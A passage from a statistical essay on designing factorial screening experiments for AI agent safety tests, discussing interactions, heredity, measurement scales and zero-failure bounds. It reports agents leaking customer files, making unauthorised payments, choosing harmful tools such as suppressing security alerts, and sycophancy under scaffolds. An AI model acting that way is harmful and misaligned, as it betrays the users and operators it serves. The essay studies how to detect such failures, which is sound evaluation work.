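Imagine an agent that leaks a customer's file only if retrieval can reach the file, its memory holds an outside address from an earlier session, and it has an email tool. This is a conjunctive failure with three settings. For k settings, the failure rate is

y = p × (1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × … × (1 + x_k)/2.

Each bracket is 1 when its setting is on and 0 when it is off. Multiplying out the brackets gives p/2^k times the sum of 1, each x, every product of two x's, and so on up to the product of all k. Every coefficient is therefore p/2^k. An effect is twice its coefficient, so all 2^k − 1 effects equal p/2^(k−1).

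Strong heredity holds, because every interaction has active parents. Hierarchy fails, because the interaction of all k settings is as large as any main effect. If the leak occurs in 60% of attempts when its three conditions are met, each of the seven main effects and interactions is 15 percentage points. With five conditions and the same 60% rate, each of the 31 effects would be under 4 points, so a main-effects screen could easily miss a leak that occurs in most attempts when all five conditions are met.

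Lenth's method detects no active effects in a full experiment on exactly these k settings. All the effects have the same size, so the PSE is 1.5 times that size and the margin of error is larger still. If one of Li's 46 experiments had followed this pattern, it would have counted in the totals as having no active effects. Adding one inert setting lets the method detect the active effects, provided that noise is small, because just over half of all the effects are then close to zero.

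Experimenters usually tolerate aliasing with high-order interactions because they expect those interactions to be small, but in the leak example the three-factor interaction is as large as the main effects. Suppose a resolution IV fraction sets an inert setting Z to the product of the three signs in that example. The estimate for Z then contains the three-factor interaction, which is 15 points, so Z looks exactly as dangerous as retrieval, memory and email. Sampling more outputs would not separate Z's effect from the interaction. In general, a conjunction of k settings can make an inert setting look dangerous unless the design has a resolution of at least k + 2. For three settings that means resolution V, which requires many more runs.

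If a condition requires a setting to be off, its bracket becomes (1 − x)/2. This changes the sign of some effects but not their sizes.

### A failure that needs one particular setting

Now take an agent that sometimes makes unauthorised payments. The wording of its prompt, the documents it retrieves and the notes in its memory may all change how often this happens, in ways that nobody can write down. But without a payment tool it cannot happen at all. Call the tool O, and let g be the failure rate with the tool present, which can depend on the other settings in any way. Then

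y = g × (1 + x_O)/2.

Every effect that does not involve O has an equal twin that does. The proof takes two lines:

1. Since x_O² = 1, x_O(1 + x_O) = 1 + x_O, and therefore x_O·y = y in every run.
2. For any product T of the other signs, the average of T·x_O·y over the full design therefore equals the average of T·y, and each effect is twice such an average.

This explains the three pairs of equal effects in the results of Ying and colleagues, such as D and D×O. O is paired with the overall average instead of another effect, and its effect is exactly twice the average failure rate. No other effect can be larger, since each is twice an average of the same failure rates with some signs reversed.

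Heredity holds for the two-factor interactions that involve O. For example, the parents of D×O are D, which is as large as the interaction, and O, which is at least as large. Hierarchy fails again, because every main effect other than O's has a two-factor interaction of the same size, and every two-factor interaction among the other settings has a three-factor interaction of the same size.

The twins lower the protection that a given resolution provides. In a resolution IV design with the product PDRO constant, where R is retrieval, the estimate for P contains D×R×O, which equals D×R. P is therefore mixed with an effect as large as a two-factor interaction, as it would be at resolution III. If PDO is constant, the estimate for P contains D×O, which equals the main effect of D. This happened in the first half of FORGE-BENCH, where the estimate for pressure included a number equal to the whole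 main effect of degraded limits. A resolution III design is supposed to keep main effects separate, but it may not do so in practice if one of its constant products contains a necessary factor.

A tester who knows which factor is necessary can avoid this problem by leaving that factor on in every run and using the design for the other settings. The FORGE-BENCH trajectories without the unsafe tool confirmed that the environment worked as intended, but they gave no information about pressure or the summary. A tester who isn't sure that the factor is necessary still needs some runs without it.

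### A failure when exactly one of two settings is on

Some failures come from a mismatch. Suppose a clean-up tool takes a list of files. The old version deletes the files on the list, and the new version keeps those and deletes everything else. The system prompt explains either the old behaviour or the new. If both are old or both are new, the agent does its job. If an operator updates only one of them, the agent deletes the wrong files. With A for the new tool and B for the new prompt, the failure rate is

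y = p × (1 − x_A·x_B)/2.

Neither x_A nor x_B appears alone in this formula, so both main effects are zero. The A×B interaction is −p, the largest possible magnitude for an effect when the failure rate never exceeds p. Both forms of sparsity hold, since there are two relevant settings and one active effect, but hierarchy and both forms of heredity fail.

The main effects can be small even if the two mismatches have different failure rates, as they probably would in practice. If the agent fails in 60% of attempts with only the new tool, 40% with only the new prompt, and none with both or neither, the main effects are +10 and −10 percentage points and the interaction is −50. A noisy screen could easily miss both main effects.

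Chipman gives an example of an interaction without parents from atmospheric science, Y = A·exp(BC). Its logarithm is log A + BC, which includes the product of B and C but neither of them alone. In a two-level experiment, the main effects of B and C would both vanish only if each factor's levels were symmetric around zero. Physical quantities such as temperature or pressure seldom have such levels. But when two software components have to match, testing both versions of each always produces this symmetry, which is a reason to expect heredity to fail more often in software than in Li's data.

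A Plackett-Burman screen of this failure would point to the wrong settings. Suppose the clean-up tool and its prompt are two of 11 settings in a 12-run design, the other nine are inert, and the agent fails in 60% of attempts when the versions differ and in none when they match. Because of partial aliasing, the nine inert settings would have estimated effects of plus or minus 20 percentage points, while the two responsible settings would have estimates of zero. Hamada and Wu's procedure would start from the inert settings and consider only interactions that involve at least one of them, so it would miss the tool-prompt interaction, A×B, unless a later round happened to select A or B. An analyst who tried all 55 interactions one by one would find that A×B alone accounts for the 12 failure rates, apart from noise.

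## Whether the assumptions hold for language model safety

The algebra shows which kinds of failure would break the assumptions, but not how often they occur. Li had 113 responses from full factorial experiments in industry, but no comparable collection seems to exist for language models. A few experiments from 2026 varied several settings and have enough published results to calculate interactions, though not all measured safety. The effects below are in percentage points and use −1/+1 coding where it applies. Some interactions would look different on a log-odds scale.

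### Sparsity

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against factor sparsity. It tests ten models in 16 simulated dilemmas in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding. In each dilemma the agent has six tools, three for a compliant course of action and three for a harmful one, such as suppressing a security alert to protect a client contract. One tool in each set of three ends the episode. The misalignment rate is the share of episodes that the agent ends with the tool from the harmful set.

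They then changed five factors in the set-up one at a time on one of the models, Qwen3-235B: the stakes, how strongly the environment resisted harmful actions, whether the prompt stated the agent's goal explicitly, what ethical framework the prompt gave, and who was liable for the outcome. Each factor had a level that moved the misalignment rate at least 12 points from the baseline of 70.3%. In an earlier run with a different baseline, each factor moved the rate by at least 11 points. All five factors matter if effects of that size count as important.

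But Wang and colleagues chose these five because they expected them to matter, and Li noted the same bias in the industrial data. A tester who instead listed everything an operator can configure would probably find more inert settings.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports more favourable results. The experiment used the LASAGNA software framework to vary eight parts of a retrieval system, and measured retrieval quality and faithfulness. Retrieval quality is a score for how well the system ranks relevant documents in its top ten results. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the final answer that the retrieved text supports. Both measure quality rather than harm, although an unfaithful answer could do harm.

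For retrieval quality, three parts stood out:

- the embedding model, which turns text into vectors for searching (16% of the variation between configurations)
- enrichment, which adds context to documents before indexing (14%)
- reranking, a second sorting of the search results (9%)

For faithfulness, the leading three were entirely different:

- query augmentation, which rewrites the question before the search (22%)
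- the agentic gate, a loop that checks the evidence or the draft answer (22%)
- compression of the retrieved text (11%)

Three important factors out of eight is close to the 41% of main effects that were active in Li's data. But a tester who cared about both outcomes would have six important factors out of eight. The two outcomes were uncorrelated across the 113 configurations that had both scores (r = −0.01).

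A safety test usually looks for several kinds of failure, and the settings that lead an agent to delete files may not be those that lead it to leak them. Factor sparsity might therefore hold for each kind of failure but not for the test as a whole, in which case a 12-run Plackett-Burman design would have to identify several different sets of active factors. The tester should analyse each kind of failure separately, because combining them into one failure rate would lose whatever sparsity there is.

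### Hierarchy

In FORGE-BENCH, three of the seven effects dominate, but the D×O interaction equals the main effect of D because failure requires the unsafe tool. These effects need not be equal in a retrieval system, where changing one part usually makes the result somewhat better or worse instead of making a failure possible. If hierarchy holds for any language model systems, retrieval systems seem likely to be among them.

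The main result of *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* seems to count against hierarchy. The experimenters started from a standard pipeline with a retrieval score of 0.412 and made one change at a time. Adding a reranker raised the score by 0.084, adding a short prefix describing each document raised it by 0.062, and switching off a filter that favours varied results raised it by 0.046. If these gains were additive, the three changes together would improve the score by 47%, but they improved it by only 17%. Across 17 such comparisons, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

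Interactions probably explain part of this. The experimenters suggest that a reranker already does some of the work of switching off the filter, which leaves less for the second change to do. However, the comparison also includes two other things:

- The combined pipeline differed from the standard one in further ways. It split documents hierarchically, for example, and merged passages after retrieval. Any harm or benefit from these changes counts towards the shortfall.
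- The three gains were the largest of 12 that the experimenters measured, on a small set of questions. The largest of several noisy estimates tend to be too high, so the prediction of 47% was probably too optimistic even without interactions.

For faithfulness, the separate gains predicted an improvement of 28%, and the best full pipeline improved by 32%. This suggests that the gains add up, but the best of many pipelines is likely to look better than it is, which could hide a shortfall from the predicted improvement.

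#### A test that the data could not support

The experimenters also committed to a formal test before collecting data, although they did not register it with a third party. They predicted that interactions between pairs of parts would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness left after removing the main effects. The test did not confirm this prediction, but that is not evidence for hierarchy, because the experiment could not show whether hierarchy holds.

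The planned model had 232 parameters, 209 of them for the 28 pairwise interactions, so the 242 planned runs were barely enough. The experimenters then dropped 63 runs that used an expensive form of enrichment, and 12 more timed out, leaving 167. Without that form of enrichment, the model has 212 parameters, still more than the 167 runs. Only 122 of the configurations had faithfulness scores, and the experimenters could recover the detailed data for just 113.

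They tried to get around this by using more than one observation per configuration. An appendix reports two versions of the analysis, which gave very different results. The last column below is the share expected from noise alone if the observations were independent.

| Unit of analysis | Observations | Share explained by interactions | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 4,820 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
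| Average for one configuration on one benchmark | 339 | 42.8% | 28.9% |

In the first version, most of the variation is random variation between answers, so the interactions explain little of the total. Averaging in the second version removes much of this random variation, but the interactions then use 92 of the 318 degrees of freedom, so they would explain about 29% of the total even if none of them were real. A 20% threshold therefore means little there. The experimenters withdrew the first version because answers from the same configuration are not independent trials, and they kept the second only as a check.

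A more useful result from the same appendix is that models with interactions predicted the scores of left-out configurations slightly less accurately than models without them. The interactions may still have been large, but the experiment could not estimate them well enough to improve the predictions. A tester with a similar budget would have the same difficulty.

Aliasing is also a concern. The experimenters checked that no three-factor interaction in a representative set had a correlation above 0.30 with any two-factor interaction in the planned design. They wanted a stricter limit but could not meet it with 242 runs. A correlation of 0.30 is close to the correlation of one third found in a 12-run Plackett-Burman design, so several moderate three-factor interactions could still add up to a noticeable bias in a two-factor estimate.

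The retrieval scores support hierarchy a little better. Only two of the 28 pairs had interactions that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons: embedding with reranking (11% of the variation) and embedding with enrichment (10%). The main effects have similar shares, but the embedding-reranking interaction has nine parameters and would explain about 5% by chance, compared with 2% for a main effect with three. Subtracting these amounts leaves roughly 6% for the interaction, 7% for reranking and 15% for embedding. On this evidence, the largest interactions are smaller than the largest main effects, but by less than the factor of four between the medians in Li's data.

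### Heredity

The phishing experiment from *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tests heredity more directly, because it used all four combinations of neutral and security-minded system and user prompts, on both Gemini 3 Flash and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of phishing emails each model blocked, according to which prompts were security-minded, followed by the effects.

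| Model | Neither prompt | User prompt only | System prompt only | Both prompts | Main effect, system | Main effect, user | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% | +32.0 | +0.9 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% | +37.4 | +10.6 | −15.4 |

The published interaction for Gemini 2.5 Flash is −30.7, again without the factor of one-half.

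On Gemini 3 Flash, the interaction has one active parent, so weak heredity holds and strong heredity fails. If each cell used all 1,000 phishing emails in the benchmark, the standard error of each effect would be about 1.2 points, and the main effect of the user prompt would be indistinguishable from zero. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, that main effect is clearly nonzero, so strong heredity holds. The interaction is about the same size in both models, but a tester who screened for main effects and dropped the inactive factors would keep the user prompt only for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

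The hierarchy assumption fits both cases poorly, since the interaction is larger than one of the main effects. Suppose a tester had added a third, inert setting and set its levels by the product of the two prompts' signs, as in a four-run fraction. On Gemini 3 Flash, the inert setting would have an estimated effect of −13.7 points and the user prompt +0.9, so the tester would investigate the inert setting instead of the user prompt.

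The published cells cover only phishing emails, and a model can block more phishing by blocking more of everything. In the main part of the study, 7% of phishing emails got through on average under the most cautious system prompt, but 57% of legitimate emails were blocked. The interaction may therefore partly reflect the model's willingness to block any email, not only its ability to recognise phishing, though that willingness would still matter to an operator.

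#### Heredity in the retrieval experiment

For retrieval quality, the two interactions that remained significant after correction are both among the three factors with the largest main effects, as strong heredity predicts. For faithfulness, the largest interaction is between query augmentation and the agentic gate, the two factors with the largest main effects.

The evidence for this last interaction is weaker than it first appeared. The initial analysis gave a p-value below one in a billion. When the experimenters accounted for the same 43 questions recurring across configurations, the p-value rose to 0.37, and they downgraded the result to "not confirmed". A follow-up experiment tested all 20 combinations of these two parts, with three repeats. It found an interaction (p = 0.007) that explained only about 3% of the variation, although half of the combinations differed by at least two points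 from the prediction obtained by adding the separate effects.

Enrichment and reranking were the only two factors that showed any sign of interacting without either having a significant main effect on faithfulness. The interaction's p-value was 0.044 before correction for 28 comparisons and 1 afterwards. About one such result in 28 tests is expected by chance, so this one is not evidence against effect heredity.

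#### Interactions between parts of an input

The largest body of evidence for heredity in language models comes from interpretability research into which parts of an input a model relies on. *ProxySPEX* (Butler et al., 2025) treats each part of an input, such as a word or an image patch, as a factor with two levels, present or masked. An earlier method, SPEX, looked for interactions by assuming that few are large. ProxySPEX also assumes a form of heredity, in which large interactions tend to come with large effects among their subsets.

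To check this, Butler and colleagues looked at the *direct subsets* of each large interaction, the sets left after removing one factor. The direct subsets of A×B×C are A×B, A×C and B×C, and those of A×B are the main effects of A and B. On average, over 80% of the direct subsets of large interactions were also large.

This is good evidence for weak heredity but weaker evidence for strong heredity. If all the large interactions involved two factors, a rate of exactly 80% would mean that between 60% and 80% of them had two large parents, as strong heredity requires. The same rate for Li's active two-factor interactions would be about 91%, although Li used a different rule for deciding which effects were large.

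A high score also does not show whether hierarchy holds, since a purely conjunctive failure would score 100% even though its interactions are as large as its main effects. The mismatch between the clean-up tool and its prompt would score zero.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to deployment settings. The experiments masked words and image patches in small models doing harmless tasks, and measured how the output changed for particular inputs. Neighbouring words often contribute to the same meaning, and each may carry part of it alone, but a deletion tool and a missing instruction are related differently. The 80% figure can reasonably be used as a reason to try heredity first, but not as an estimate of how often heredity holds in a safety test.

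### Effects that change sign

Interactions mislead a screening experiment most when a setting helps under some conditions and harms under others, because its main effect can then be close to zero. Two of the 2026 studies report such reversals, one between models and the other between baselines.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models under four configurations on four benchmarks, using 60,112 scored responses. In the simplest configuration, the model answered each question directly. The other three used a *scaffold*, software that organises several model calls into one system. In the map-reduce scaffold, for example, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

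One benchmark measured sycophancy with 500 opinion questions in which the user's view is apparent. The score is the percentage of answers that resist the user's view, so a higher score means less sycophancy. Five of the models have usable results.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
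| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

A tester going by the pooled change of +0.4 points would drop map-reduce from further study, although it changed the results of two of the five models by more than 16 points.

Opus and Llama are the two extremes, so comparing only them exaggerates how much the models differ. Across the published scores for all 20 combinations of model and configuration, differences between models account for 79% of the variation, the average effect of the configuration for 0.5%, and the interaction between the two for 20%. Sampling error could explain only about a tenth of the interaction. For sycophancy, then, hierarchy fails badly for the configuration, because its interaction with the model accounts for far more of the variation than its average effect does.

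Sycophancy is also the most extreme case. When Gringras pooled all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the average score by 7.3 points, so a tester would at least have noticed that it mattered. The interaction between model and configuration accounted for only slightly more variation than the configuration itself. The changes under map-reduce ranged from −15.5 points for Opus to +0.9 for Llama.

#### What the scaffold changed

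The map-reduce scaffold also changed the test, so the measured rise in Opus's sycophancy and fall in Llama's may not reflect a change in how sycophantic the models are. The original questions were multiple choice, but most of the separate calls received no answer options, and only the final call included the full question. When Gringras restored the options in a test on two of the other benchmarks, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost accuracy, but Llama recovered none.

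The scoring also counted responses with no recognisable answer as failures. For Opus, these rose from 0.3% of multiple-choice responses to 5.7% under map-reduce. Excluding them reduces Opus's overall decline on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. Part of the interaction may therefore come from how the models handle a broken question format rather than how they respond to social pressure.

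The content of the sub-questions is another possible cause. In about half of Opus's cases, the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus resisted the user's view in 19% of these cases and in 46% of the others. Gringras treats this result as exploratory because the questions that led to such sub-questions may have differed in other ways.

A scaffold bundles several settings together, because it changes the number of calls, the instructions in each call and the information each call receives. In a follow-up on the six models, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the instructions. On a benchmark of social bias, strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.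 On each benchmark, the effect had the same sign in every model, though its size varied widely. This suggests that more narrowly defined settings may have more consistent effects, which is a reason to split a bundled setting into its parts before screening.

Narrow settings can still interact with the task. One of the other scaffolds added a critic that reviewed each answer for bias and other problems. On ambiguous questions in the bias benchmark, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions that could be answered from the passage, it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the critic's main effect is −7.6 points, and its interaction with the kind of question is 9.4 points. The critic would have appeared slightly beneficial if the test had contained only ambiguous questions.

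The phishing study, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, also reports that the same added permission to override a default judgement increased false alarms by 2.6 points in one model and by 65 in another. A tester who screens settings on one model and deploys another assumes that the settings interact little with the choice of model. It would be safer to run the same fraction separately on each model that matters. This multiplies the number of outputs, but the tester has to set up each configuration only once.

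#### A reversal between two experiments

The second reversal concerns the ethical framework in the study by Wang and colleagues. They ran their analysis once from each of two baselines, which were supposed to differ only in how the environment responded to harmful actions. With medium feedback, the environment gave strong warnings but carried out the action, while with high feedback it refused. The table shows how each change to the baseline altered the misalignment rate, in percentage points.

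| Change to the baseline | From medium feedback (70.3%) | From high feedback (79.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian framework | +28.4 | −22.9 |
| Virtue framework | +22.6 | −9.8 |
| Low stakes | +17.9 | −11.3 |
| Rule-based framework | −4.7 | −7.8 |
| Goal left implicit | −26.1 | −18.0 |
| Agent liable | −12.7 | −16.9 |
| User liable | +6.6 | +8.5 |

Three of the seven changes have opposite signs in the two columns. The utilitarian prompt told the agent to maximise overall welfare, even if that meant being flexible about rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that this leads the agent to comply when the environment blocks violations and to justify violations when it permits them. If the four relevant rates came from a single experiment, the interaction between the utilitarian framework and feedback would be about −26 points, while the main effect of the framework would be +3 points.

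But they came from two experiments, and something else changed between them. Both experiments included the plain baseline at all three levels of feedback. The misalignment rates in these conditions should have been about the same both times, but they were not.

| Feedback, with all else at baseline | Main experiment | Earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64.1% | 79.7% |
| Medium | 70.3% | 90.8% |
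| Low | 98.7% | 93.5% |

A constant difference between the experiments would not matter, because each effect is measured relative to its own experiment's baseline. But the earlier experiment's rate was 20.5 points higher at medium feedback and 5.2 points lower at low feedback. This unexplained discrepancy of nearly 26 points is about half of the 51-point swing in the utilitarian effect, and it would be enough to turn the 22.9-point decrease into a small increase.

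The cause is not clear. Wang and colleagues say that both experiments used the same model and scenarios. However, one language model generated the scenarios and another simulated the environment, so small differences in how the experimenters set up these two models could have affected many episodes at once. There were also only 16 scenarios, and repeating them more often would not show how much the results depend on which scenarios the generator produced.

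Feedback is aliased with the experiment, because all the utilitarian runs with high feedback came from the earlier experiment and all those with medium feedback came from the later one. No analysis of the utilitarian runs alone can separate the two effects. Running the four combinations together, in random order and on the same scenarios, would separate them and require few resources. For now, the reversal is a plausible hypothesis. The more secure findings are that leaving the goal implicit and making the agent liable reduced misalignment in both experiments.

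### How common large interactions are

Several interactions in the safety experiments are at least as large as a main effect. These results do not show that most pairs of deployment settings interact this strongly, because the researchers did not choose their settings at random. Ying and colleagues, for example, built FORGE-BENCH to study how its three settings combine, and had good reason to expect an interaction. Such experiments could show large interactions nearly every time, even if large interactions were rare among all the pairs of settings that an operator could vary.

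Reporting adds to this bias. Gringras planned the tests for interactions in advance and published the full tables, but the figures most likely to be quoted are the −16.8 and +18.8 points for two models on one benchmark. Readers who see only those two will overestimate how much scaffolds usually interact with models.

The retrieval experiment comes closest to an unselected sample, because it covered all 28 pairs of its eight factors. Two pairs (7%) had clear interactions for retrieval quality, and one (4%) did for faithfulness before the experimenters downgraded it. In Li's industrial data, the rate was 11% of two-factor interactions. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the retrieval analysis used a stricter threshold and had little power to detect moderate interactions, so its true rate may be higher. Still, the experiment gives no sign that interactions are far more common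 in language model software than in factories, at least for measures of quality.

Failures of agents may be different because many of them depend on a necessary factor, which produces large interactions. A tester can often identify such factors without an experiment by asking what the agent would need to cause the harm. With those factors fixed, the remaining settings might behave more like the parts of a retrieval system. In FORGE-BENCH, holding the unsafe tool fixed leaves pressure and degraded limits, with main effects of 6.3 and 45.7 points and an interaction of 5.0, so hierarchy holds in that half of the data. This is only one example with two settings, but it suggests that some apparent failures of hierarchy come from including a factor the tester already knew was important.

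Weak heredity has held up best so far among the assumptions about which interactions to expect. Each of the clear interactions above had at least one parent with a substantial main effect, counting the model and the kind of question as factors. Strong heredity failed for the user prompt on Gemini 3 Flash and for map-reduce on the sycophancy benchmark, so a main effect near zero is not a good enough reason to discard a setting. But the evidence for weak heredity comes from a narrow range of cases. None of these experiments varied two components that have to match, such as a tool and the prompt that describes it, where an interaction seems most likely to occur without a substantial main effect from either parent.

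## Rare failures, measurement scales and prompt wording

Whether two settings interact can depend on the scale used to measure failure. The interactions so far are in percentage points, but statisticians often analyse yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds. If p is the failure rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression, the standard method for such outcomes, assumes effects add up on this scale.

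### The same data on two scales

The effect of goal pressure in FORGE-BENCH looks quite different on the two scales when the unsafe tool is available. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of failure at high pressure divided by the odds at low pressure.

| Limits on the agent | Low pressure | High pressure | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.7% | 10.0% | +1.3 points | 1.17 |
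| Degraded | 49.3% | 60.7% | +11.3 points | 1.58 |

In percentage points, the effect of pressure is more than eight times as large when the limits are degraded as when they are not, but the odds ratios for pressure in the two conditions are fairly similar. The interaction is 79% as large as the main effect of pressure in percentage points (5.0 against 6.3) and 49% as large in log-odds (0.15 against 0.31).

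The interaction shrinks because a fixed change in log-odds changes a probability much more near 50% than near zero. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises 49.3% to 60.7%, but raises 8.7% only to 13.1%. If pressure had this odds ratio in both rows, its effects would still differ by about 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 10 points, and the other 3 could easily be noise. The evidence for an interaction is weak on both scales. The 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.6 points, and the ratio of the two odds ratios is 1.35, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 3.34.

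*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves a related result for ratios of rates. If two factors both raise a risk and their effects multiply, the joint effect must exceed the sum of the separate effects. If one factor multiplies the baseline rate by a and the other by b, the joint rate exceeds the additive prediction by (a − 1)(b − 1) times the baseline, which is positive whenever a and b are both above 1. Two settings that both make failures more common must therefore interact in percentage points, in ratios, or in both, so a claim that they interact means little unless it names the scale.

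Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is never removable, because a transformation that preserves the order of the rates cannot turn an increase into a decrease. The phishing experiment had such a reversal, in which security wording in the user prompt raised recall under a neutral system prompt and lowered it under a security-minded one. The respective odds ratios were 1.85 and 0.09 on Gemini 3 Flash, and 3.0 and 0.30 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

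The main effects in that experiment are less stable across scales. In percentage points, the main effect of the user prompt was about zero on Gemini 3 Flash and +10.6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In log-odds, it was −0.89 on Gemini 3 Flash and −0.05 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero if each cell had 1,000 emails. Strong heredity therefore fails for Gemini 3 Flash in percentage points and for Gemini 2.5 Flash in log-odds. On either scale, screening on main effects would drop the user prompt for one of the two models, although it matters in both.

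### Which scale to use

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding what to fix, because they reflect the number of failures. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The joint figure would be about 221 if the effects multiplied and about 31 if they added. The researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The data were consistent with additive effects, so stopping would prevent roughly as many cancers per person with or without asbestos exposure, and a special programme seemed unnecessary. On the ratio scale, the same data show a strong negative interaction, which could wrongly suggest that smoking matters less for exposed workers.

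*Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) cites a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a consensus for using absolute risks in public health and clinical decisions. An operator's decisions are similar. In FORGE-BENCH, removing the urgent wording would prevent about 1 failure per 100 trajectories when the limits are intact and 11 when they are degraded.

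Log-odds are more useful than percentage-point differences for carrying a result to a setting with a different baseline. Safety tests often use scenarios that provoke failures, so their failure rates are much higher than in deployment. If a safeguard lowers the rate from 50% to 39% in a test, it cannot also remove 11 points from a rate of 0.1%. Applying the test's odds ratio to the deployment rate always gives a possible rate, although the ratio may differ in deployment. Interactions may also be smaller in log-odds, as with pressure and degraded limits, which would make effect hierarchy a safer assumption.

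However, an odds ratio depends on which other variables the analysis includes. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests and tools to carry them out. Replacing an ethical system prompt with a neutral one raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. These pooled rates give an odds ratio of 5.6, but the published odds ratio is 11.47. The published ratio would be expected to be higher if the analysis gave models or scenarios their own baselines. For example, suppose two models have failure rates of 1% and 50%, and a prompt multiplies the odds of failure by 10 in each. Their rates become 9.2% and 90.9%, but the odds ratio computed from the average rates is only 2.9. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the average of the two differences equals the difference between the averages.

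The tester can avoid committing readers to either scale by publishing the number of failures in every run.

### Runs without failures

If a run has no failures, its estimated log-odds of failure are minus infinity. Logistic regression has no finite estimate for at least one coefficient when a setting, or a combination of settings, perfectly predicts the outcome for some of the data. Statisticians call this *separation*.

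Software may not make the problem obvious. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, give an example from a survey of 659 people about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited the lake. A standard logistic regression in R returned a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. The correct estimate is infinite, and 15.98 is where the algorithm stopped. An analyst who trusted the p-value would drop a variable that predicted visits perfectly.

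The same thing would happen to the unsafe tool in FORGE-BENCH, since no trajectory failed without it. A tester who screened settings by these p-values would discard the setting with the largest effect. Stata, another statistics program, by default removes both the variable and the observations it predicts perfectly. In FORGE-BENCH this would leave the 600 trajectories with the tool, which is a sensible set to analyse, but the tester would need to notice that Stata had dropped half of the data.

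The interaction between degraded limits and the tool can't be estimated in log-odds, because without the tool there were no failures in 300 trajectories with intact limits or in 300 with degraded limits. These results are compatible with almost any odds ratio. In percentage points, the interaction is clear, at 22.8.

Several methods keep the estimates finite. Firth's correction adds a small penalty to the fit. For a single run with y failures in n outputs, it is equivalent to estimating the failure rate as

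(y + 0.5)/(n + 1).

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same formula to refusal rates. A Bayesian analysis gets a similar result from a prior that makes huge coefficients unlikely. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses a heavy-tailed, bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which hardly changes the coefficients that the data can determine. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, also works. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) found that ordinary logistic fits were often unstable in simulations with three predictors, 100 observations and a 1% event rate, while ridge estimates stayed finite.

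These methods prevent absurd estimates, but the finite values they give depend partly on the penalty or the prior. By the formula above, a run with no failures in 150 outputs has log-odds of −5.7, and one with no failures in 1,500 has −8.0. If no trajectory without the tool ever failed, the tool's estimated effect in log-odds would therefore keep growing as the tester collected more trajectories. Rusch and colleagues note that more data can remove separation when the zeros are due to chance. In FORGE-BENCH the zeros follow from the definition of a failure, so more data would not help.

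#### What zero failures can rule out

A run without failures still limits how high the true rate can be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 150 outputs is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.0%. With 300 outputs, it is about 1.0%. Ying and colleagues give 1.26% for their groups of 300 because they use a two-sided interval and a different approximation. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

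The bound assumes independent outputs. In Lumen-bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in 6,480 trials each, which would give a bound of 0.05%. But those trials came from 108 scenarios, each in 60 versions that differed in language, social pressure and system prompt. Counting scenarios rather than trials is safer for a claim about new scenarios. Zero out of 108 gives a bound of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which each model would take a harmful action in at least one of the 60 versions.

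### Sample sizes for rare failures

An effect estimated from yes-or-no outcomes has a simple standard error. In a balanced two-level design with R runs and n independent outputs per run, it is

SE = (2/R) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n),

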